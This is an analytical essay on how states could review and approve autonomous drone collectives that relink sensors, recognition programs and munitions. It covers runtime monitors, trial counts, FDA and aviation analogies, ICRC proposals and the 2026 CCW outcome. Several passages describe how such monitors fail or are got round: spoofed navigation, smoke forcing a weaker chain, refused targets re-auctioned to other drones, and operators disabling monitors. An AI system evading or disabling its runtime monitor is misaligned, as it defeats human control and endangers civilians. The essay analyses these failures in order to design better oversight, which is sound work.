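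*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that ties each AI system to a legally responsible person and checks the system's acts, as they happen, against machine-readable instruments that reflect the law in force at that moment. The paper discusses a military mission plan as one such instrument, and its definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons and groups of cooperating agents. But it is mainly about who is responsible for what a machine does, which is a different question from whether a weapon is lawful.

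No state or author appears to have put coverage and containment in one test for weapons reviews. The two-part test combines these proposals and is not an established legal standard.

### Which limits can a monitor enforce?

A runtime monitor is a component that checks a system during operation and blocks or stops it when it leaves set limits. The table gives some limits that E might contain.

| Limit | Example | What the monitor checks | What can go wrong |
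|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted links | A list of approved chains | The identity and software version of each part | A part reports the wrong version |
| Target types | Tanks and troop carriers only | The recognition program's answer and its certainty | The monitor depends on the program it is checking |
| Area | One valley | Position from satellite navigation | An enemy transmits false signals |
| Duration | Two hours | A clock | Civilians arrive within the two hours |
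| Number of strikes | Four | A count that the drones share | The count arrives late |
| Age of data | Coordinates no more than one second old | The time stamp | Clocks disagree |
| Sensor quality | A minimum sharpness | The image | The image is a sharp picture of a decoy |

A limit can be a formula as well as a list. Suppose reviewers accept a total error of 20 metres. In the earlier example of the moving lorry, the sensor and the munition could each be wrong by 5 metres, which leaves 10 metres for the vehicle's own movement. If the vehicle travels at *v* metres a second, its coordinates can be at most

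10 / *v* seconds old.

The limit is one second for the lorry moving at 10 metres a second, so the monitor would block the program that takes 20 seconds. The same program would be just fast enough for a vehicle moving at half a metre a second. This rule would catch slow chains that nobody had thought to test, as long as the sensor measured speed correctly.

Monitors also need time to act. If a drone flies at 40 metres a second and takes 2.5 seconds to detect a boundary and turn, the monitor has to intervene at least 100 metres before the boundary. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), which compares research on monitors in aviation, robotics and driving, lists the assumptions on which monitors depend, including timing, how the system moves, what it can sense, whether the monitor has the authority to intervene, and whether engineers have implemented it correctly. The paper also calls for testing monitors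 with deliberate violations. For example, testers could order a collective to form forbidden links. If the monitor blocked all of 3,000 attempts, they could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts of that kind.

Some rules are harder to check than a list of links. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, 2026) describes monitors for software agents that must obey rules of engagement, the law of targeting, and protections for medical and humanitarian activity. Separate monitors check different aspects of a rule, and the system combines their verdicts into one decision and records the clause behind it. A monitor can return an uncertain verdict, so a component's guess cannot produce a definite refusal. Four in five episodes still ended in a compliant outcome after a refusal.

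A weapon needs a stricter rule for handling doubt, because an uncertain verdict must never permit a strike. The ICRC notes that the Protocol presumes a person is a civilian in case of doubt, with a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes.

### How do medicine, aviation and driving approve bounded change?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a detailed procedure. Under a law of December 2022, a manufacturer can change a device without a new application if the change follows a "predetermined change control plan" that the agency has already authorised. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain, and the FDA issued the current edition in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

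- a description of the planned changes, which should be few and specific enough to test
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing it against pass marks fixed in advance, and installing the new version
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

Every change must keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer that departs from the plan will probably need a new application, and the agency can seize the product or seek an injunction. Changes to the plan generally need authorisation too.

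Weapons reviewers could borrow several of these rules. The FDA regards a new make of the same kind of scanner as a suitable change for a plan, but is more cautious about new kinds of input. By the same logic, reviewers could accept a new model of camera more readily than a radar in place of a camera. The FDA also guards partly against gradual drift, much as the US Army's regulation does, by requiring a manufacturer that claims a new device is equivalent to an older one to compare it with the older device as it was before any changes under that device's plan.

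The procedure usually assumes that someone can test a change before installing it, but there is no time for that when a collective relinks in flight. The agency will consider changes that software makes automatically and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them, but it acknowledges that such changes add complexity. The agency is also independent of the manufacturer, whereas a state reviews weapons that it wants for itself.

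Aviation engineers use runtime assurance when they cannot fully verify a complex controller. The complex controller flies the aircraft while a much simpler monitor and a backup controller, both of which the engineers can verify, run alongside it. If the aircraft approaches a limit, such as a minimum height, the monitor switches control to the backup. The engineers have to show that the switch happens early enough for the backup to recover the aircraft. A collective could use a similar monitor to block any chain that is not on an approved list, so reviewers would not have to predict which chain an auction will choose. The backup is harder to copy because no single manoeuvre is always safe for an armed munition, whereas an aircraft that is about to hit the ground can usually climb.

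For driverless cars, the equivalent of E is the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which a manufacturer designs an automated driving system. These may include road types, speeds, weather and times of day. At the domain's edge, the system has to hand over to a driver or, if it is highly automated, bring the car to a low-risk state, for example by pulling over. A weapons reviewer could likewise state every condition explicitly, including the maximum rainfall. But a car keeps the same sensors and software throughout a journey, so its domain does not have to limit the links between them. A car also does not normally face an enemy trying to force it out of its domain.

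### What happens to the worked example?

The invented collective had 252 possible chains, which would need 75,600 trials. Suppose that E permits only one sensor at a time, two of the three recognition programs and two of the four munition types. That leaves

6 × 2 × 2 = 24 chains,

and at 300 trials each, testers need about 7,200. At 20 live trials a day, the work takes about a year instead of more than ten.

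The number of joint configurations falls even further. If the collective carries one munition of each permitted type, and each can use any of the 12 combinations of sensor and program, there are

12² = 144

joint configurations, down from about 15.8 million. Testers could simulate each of them 300 times in about seven hours, with 100 computers and one minute per run. They could therefore look for interactions between chains directly, without having to guess which ones matter.

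The commander would also have to understand only 12 target profiles instead of 63. Article 36 (2019) proposed banning systems whose target profiles change in use without a commander's approval, and a commander could realistically approve 12 before launch.

The limits remove 228 chains, about 90 per cent of the total. The collective can no longer combine a camera with an infrared sensor, so it may have to stop identifying vehicles at night. If one of its two programs fails, it has only one left. Reviewers also need to choose carefully which munitions to exclude. If they demand more reliability from munitions that can do more harm, excluding the largest saves the most testing. Excluding the smallest could leave commanders with nothing suitable for a target near houses.

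The figure of 7,200 assumes that reviewers reject E altogether if any chain fails a trial. In that case, an E that contains a chain with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more has at most a 5 per cent chance of approval. But good chains would hardly ever pass either. If each chain failed only once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of completing all the trials without a failure would be

0.999⁷²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.07 per cent.

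Reviewers could remove the chains that fail and approve the rest, but each bad chain would then have its own chance of passing by luck. In the worst case, where all 24 have a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent, the chance that at least one passes is 70 per cent. To reduce that to 5 per cent, testers need about 615 trials without a failure for each chain, or 14,760 in total. Reviewers should therefore decide before testing starts whether their stated confidence applies to each chain separately or to E as a whole.

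### What if the monitor cannot measure the decisive fact?

Many legal limits depend on facts that no sensor in the collective can measure. If E permits an incendiary weapon to strike only empty buildings, a drone overhead may be unable to detect people inside. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only while the army uses it that way, but a sensor may record the same shape and heat before, during and after. E can avoid that problem by permitting only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, but the monitor may still miss civilians nearby.

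Armed forces use most existing autonomous weapons in places without civilians, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. The people who guard the barriers supply the fact that the machine cannot measure. A collective could rely on people in the same way, through a permission that expires. Suppose observers confirm that an area is empty and the permission lasts ten minutes. People walking at 5 kilometres an hour can cover

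5,000 × 10/60 ≈ 833 metres

in that time, so there must also be an empty margin at least that wide around the area. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 8 kilometres, so the force would have to close the roads as well. A city has no such margins, and a monitor that works perfectly cannot create them. If lawfulness depends on the absence of civilians, E has to exclude the city.

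### Can lawful strikes add up to an unlawful attack?

A monitor that checks strikes one at a time can miss their combined effect. For example, a town might have two bridges to its only hospital, with an enemy troop carrier on each. Civilians would have to take a detour if one bridge were destroyed, but could not reach the hospital if both were. Each strike might be proportionate while the other bridge still stands, so the monitor could approve both.

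The ICRC accepts that users can sometimes judge the military advantage of several strikes together, for example when loitering munitions attack radars as part of one operation against an air-defence system. If the strikes aren't connected in this way, users have to judge the advantage of each one separately. The expected civilian harm includes foreseeable indirect effects. For example, if one of the two bridges to a hospital has already been destroyed, whoever destroys the second has to justify the harm from cutting the hospital off.

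A limit on the total number of strikes would help, but if the network is congested, two drones might each use the last permitted strike. Engineers can avoid this by giving each drone its own quota before launch. The drones then don't need to exchange messages to stay within the limit, but a drone that finds no targets leaves its quota unused. For the bridges, the commander could place one of them off limits.

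### Can stopping cause harm?

Refusing to strike is usually the safe response when a collective is searching for enemy vehicles. But when it is shooting down missiles aimed at a town, a monitor that shuts it down because one radar has left its limits may cause deaths. A sensible E for a defensive system might let it continue with a degraded radar but require a human to confirm each interception, if there is time.

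Stopping is also difficult for a munition in flight. Landing in a village would leave an unexploded warhead there, and self-destructing overhead would drop fragments on the people below. E therefore has to specify where a stopped munition goes, such as an empty field that it can reach from anywhere in the permitted area. A munition may be unable to turn away in its last few seconds, so the monitor has to complete its checks before then. The ICRC wants any weapon that its users cannot deactivate to have an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup.

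Sometimes the system does not have to stop. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), which is not about weapons, describes software that steers a system to keep it within permitted regions. A collective might similarly switch to another approved sensor when smoke begins to degrade its camera.

Recombination can also defeat a refusal. If a monitor blocks one drone's strike and the drones auction their tasks, the software may offer the same target to another drone. Suppose that each of six chains has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a civilian lorry, and that their errors are independent. If the software tries them in turn, the chance that one of them accepts the lorry is

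1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 per cent.

Engineers can prevent this by making the monitor record the reason for each refusal, as Kekatos's monitors do. If the camera image was too blurred, it is reasonable to try another sensor. If the vehicle looked civilian, the refusal should apply to the whole collective until a person has examined the evidence.

### What if an enemy pushes the system to its limits?

An enemy can influence which configuration a collective uses. Suppose reviewers had approved an average of up to 2 mistaken identifications per 100 civilian lorries. In the earlier example, the camera chain makes 1 and the radar chain makes 4, so the collective stays within the limit if it uses the camera at least two-thirds of the time. An enemy who lays smoke forces it to use the radar all the time, which doubles the average to 4. Coverage protects against this because it applies to each configuration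 separately, so if the limit is 2 per cent, E cannot include the radar chain.

False navigation signals could make a collective calculate that it is over the permitted valley when it is over a town. The monitor needs an independent source of position data, such as terrain images, because it will make the same error if it uses the same receiver. The ICRC expects users to understand how a weapon reacts to such deception before they activate it.

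Jamming could also make the monitor stop the collective repeatedly. That may protect civilians, but soldiers whose drones keep failing to strike will be tempted to switch the monitor off. Because containment depends on people as well as software, a unit should not be able to disable the monitor or widen E without approval from the authority that set the limits.

### Can useful limits be narrow enough to test?

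The 7,200 trials cover only one set of conditions. If E permits use by day and night, in clear weather and rain, and over open and wooded country, there are eight settings, and testers need

24 × 8 × 300 = 57,600

trials. That is not far short of the 75,600 for all 252 chains in a single setting. If E also permits pairs of sensors, the number of chains rises to 84 and the number of trials to 201,600. Simulation can do much of this work, but someone still has to validate the model in rain and among trees.

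A state could begin with a narrow E and widen it as evidence accumulates, treating each extension as a new approval. Missions inside the limits would produce some of that evidence, but only about the chains forces had used and the conditions they had encountered. If no set of limits is both narrow enough to test and wide enough to be useful, the state would have to fix the configuration before each mission or keep the collective out of service.

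## Should international rules set the limits that national reviews apply?

At present, each state decides how strict the limits in an approval must be. Suppose two states test the radar chain from the earlier example, which mistakes 4 in 100 civilian lorries for troop carriers. One state's reviewers might accept 5 mistakes in 100 and the other's only 1, and IHL sets no figure to settle which is right. Governments disagree about whether to leave such judgements to national reviews or set common limits by treaty.

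States have debated whether international rules should set these limits mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its parties set up the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in 2016, according to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a decision.

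### The case for leaving the limits to national reviews

In 2022, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed that the expert group agree on principles and good practices rather than a treaty. In their view, IHL already governs autonomous weapons, and states mainly need to apply it well, including through rigorous reviews. By 2016, several states had already suggested national reviews as a basis for dealing with these weapons, according to *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Minor 2016), a briefing for the campaign group Article 36.

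One argument for letting national reviews set their own limits is that a reviewer can examine a particular system and its test results, whereas treaty drafters have to write one rule for systems that may not exist yet. For example, the ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians are present. Read literally, that rule could prohibit using Iron Dome to defend a town. A national reviewer could approve such a system on evidence that it intercepts missiles where the debris will do little harm.

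In September 2026, Russia told a meeting preparing for the CCW's next review conference that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia also wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control, and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that attacks cause.

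The six states behind the 2022 proposal are not a bloc in the same sense. Five of them, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, responded favourably to a draft text on 3 September 2026, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). That text was not a treaty, so a state could support it and still oppose binding rules. The sixth, the United States, proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

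### Why the ICRC wants more than reviews

The ICRC considers legal reviews essential but "not a substitute" for international limits. It derives its proposed limits from existing law, so it expects a rigorous review to lead to many of them anyway. But states disagree about what existing law requires, and a treaty would give them a common answer. Austria similarly warned at the September meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law.

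Minor adds that the state that wants a weapon should not be the only judge of whether it is acceptable, because one government's narrow reading of the law could permit a technology that affects everyone. Reviews examine one weapon at a time, while Minor's main concern is the overall loss of human control over force.

Minor also argues that few states carry out reviews at all. A treaty would have the same problem because somebody has to check weapons against its limits. A government that ignores Article 36 might not check its drone swarms against a new treaty either.

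Officials could check simple limits more easily than they can decide whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the ICRC cites as a model, exempts certain munitions from its ban only if they contain fewer than ten submunitions, which an official can count. Each submunition must also be designed to engage a single target object and have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

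### What would the ICRC's rules settle for a reviewer?

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and placing several restrictions on all others. The table shows how these rules would apply to a collective.

| Proposed rule | What it would settle | What reviewers would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| No weapon whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | A state could not field a collective and hope to learn its behaviour in combat | How much evidence makes a collective predictable |
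| No weapon that targets people | No chain could use a person as its target profile | Whether the software could form such a chain by accident |
| Only targets that are military by nature | Tanks and radars would be allowed, but not a bus carrying soldiers | How often a chain may mistake a lorry for a tank |
| Limits on duration, area and number of strikes | Every approval would need such limits | The figures, and whether they apply to each drone or to the group |
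| Use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | Towns would generally be excluded | How forces confirm that an area is empty |
| Supervision and deactivation by a human wherever feasible, and otherwise self-destruction or neutralisation | A collective could not operate without a way to stop it | Whether an operator can keep up with links that form in seconds |

The ICRC lists "certain swarm technologies" separately from machine learning in its examples of weapons likely to be unpredictable. A swarm that follows fixed rules could therefore fall under the ban, although the ICRC does not specify which swarms it means. Users would have to be able to predict a weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", and reviewers would still have to decide whether, say, 300 trials of each chain were enough to meet that standard.

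The ban on targeting people would leave less to the reviewer's judgement. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. Reviewers would no longer have to determine whether software can recognise a surrendering soldier.

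The proposed ban covers both the design and the use of a weapon, which matters for a collective because its software can relink its parts. Suppose one of the three recognition programs in the worked example detects people so that the drones can hold fire near them. If the software relinked that program to a munition, the people it detected could become targets. To comply, engineers would have to block the program from selecting targets, which would remove 84 of the 252 possible chains, but the drones could still use it to hold fire near people.

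Limits on the number of strikes depend on what counts as one system. Suppose a treaty allowed each autonomous weapon system four strikes in an operation, and a state had a group of 20 drones carrying four munitions each. If the group were one system, it could make four strikes. If each drone were a system, the group could make

20 × 4 = 80.

A treaty that gave a number without defining the unit would reward states for dividing their collectives into as many systems as possible.

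### What does the UN expert group's text say about reviews?

On 4 September 2026, the expert group adopted a report with a "set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). All the parties accepted these elements, but they are not binding.

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of December 2025 followed Article 36 closely on reviews. It also provided that states "should" review later modifications with a "significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Because this was a recommendation, even a state outside Additional Protocol I could accept it without conceding a legal duty. But the draft did not settle whether a collective is modified when it swaps sensors as its designers intended.

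The draft also recommended that systems be unable to change their "mission parameters" significantly without human intervention. This would not necessarily prevent a collective from switching from a camera to a radar, because the switch leaves the type of target, the area and the duration unchanged, even if it quadruples the number of mistakes. For the provision to cover the switch, the commander would have to include the approved chains among the mission parameters.

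The chair's revisions of 3 September show how difficult it was to find acceptable wording. The chair replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material" to reduce ambiguity, though neither word is precisely defined in the existing tests for a new review. The text had also required ensuring that people understand a system. Because actual understanding is hard to guarantee, the chair changed this to ensuring that they can understand it. A collective with 63 target profiles might meet the weaker requirement even if its commander had studied only a few of them.

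The chair also removed the December draft's paragraph saying that states "shall refrain" from making or acquiring systems that they cannot use in compliance with IHL. The paragraph would have stated the consequence of a failed review, which Article 36 does not. Some delegations objected that "shall" was treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia welcomed the fact that the revised draft still included legal reviews.

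The adopted report describes lethal autonomous weapon systems as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The December draft had called for a "functionally integrated" combination. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari explains that the draft wording suggested a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to operate. Under that wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not be part of the system, because the battery can fire without it. The chair considered the new wording equivalent, but Sari doubts this.

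Sari points out that the nodes in a network that find, validate and strike a target may change with circumstances. Under the new wording, it may therefore be impossible to determine in advance which combination of nodes is the weapon system. The wording also covers any combination "capable" of these tasks, so a sensor might belong to the system merely because it could contribute. If so, states might have to review equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare.

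If "operating together" is decisive, the scout drone that supplies coordinates for four minutes is part of the system only for those minutes, but if capability is decisive, it is always part of the system, as would be almost every other sensor in a fully networked force. A treaty based on this wording would need a further test, such as whether the state plans or can reasonably foresee the link.

The ICRC called the elements in the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, but objected that they did not ban targeting people or restrict targets to those that are military by nature. It also wanted to keep the requirements for predictability and for testing in "realistic and variable" environments. Its working paper contains no specific proposals on legal reviews or swarms.

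### What did governments decide in November 2026?

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the expert group's text. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of that text, including 66 CCW parties, just over half of all parties to the convention. Halfway through the conference, the campaign reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that the number of states in favour of binding rules had reached 98.

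Under the consensus rule, this was not enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the parties weakened the proposal during the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text was still a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to Russian and American opposition.

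The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026), the expert group will work on it until 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. Løvold expects that Russia or the United States could still block a binding protocol at a later meeting.

For now, reviewers have no new limits to apply, and Article 36 still binds its parties. States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate them outside the CCW, as happened with anti-personnel mines. The CCW restricted those mines in 1980 and tightened its rules in 1996. Most states found this insufficient and negotiated a separate convention, which banned the mines in 1997.

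A separate treaty without the main military powers would set common limits for its parties but could complicate coalitions. Suppose a party to the treaty fires a munition at a target that an ally's program has selected. If the ally has not joined, its own legal obligations might allow the program to include people among its target profiles. The party's reviewers would have to make sure that the program could never assign such targets to the munition.

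### What could states reveal about their reviews?

States can compare review procedures without waiting for a treaty. The December draft encouraged them to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. This work has already begun at meetings in Sydney and Geneva. The table lists what states could disclose about a collective without publishing the review itself.

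| Question | What a state could disclose | What it could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewers assess? | Whether they treated the collective as one system | The models of sensor and munition |
| What prompts a new review? | The kinds of change, such as a new type of sensor | The changes it is planning |
| How much testing is enough? | The trials and confidence level it requires for each chain | Error rates in smoke or at night |
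| What happens to unapproved chains? | Whether a monitor blocks them | How the monitor recognises them |
| Who can suspend the system? | The responsible office | The faults that led to a suspension |

Such answers would let allies find out before an operation whether one had reviewed whole chains and the other only components. They could then exchange the secret details needed for the links they planned to use.

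States would have to consider what their answers reveal when combined. If a state disclosed that it required 300 trials for each chain and had completed 7,200, anyone could calculate that it had tested 24 chains. If it later reported only 23 approved chains, an enemy that had just introduced a new method of jamming might guess that it worked. States could avoid this by disclosing the general rule but not the totals.

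A state could also publish a good procedure and not follow it. Minor describes ideas from other fields of regulation that go beyond voluntary exchange, including publishing certain results, automatically reopening a review when new evidence of harm appears, and involving independent bodies in enforcement. An independent body with access to secret files could confirm that a state had tested the chains it claimed to, without revealing the results. Governments that oppose even a mandate to negotiate seem unlikely to accept such a body, but a group of allies might.

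Minor also recommends discussing reviews separately from autonomous weapons, so that the discussion covers all weapons. This would help with collectives in which an operator confirms each target, because a treaty on autonomous weapons may not cover them. A slow program in such a collective can send old coordinates to a munition even if a person has approved the strike.
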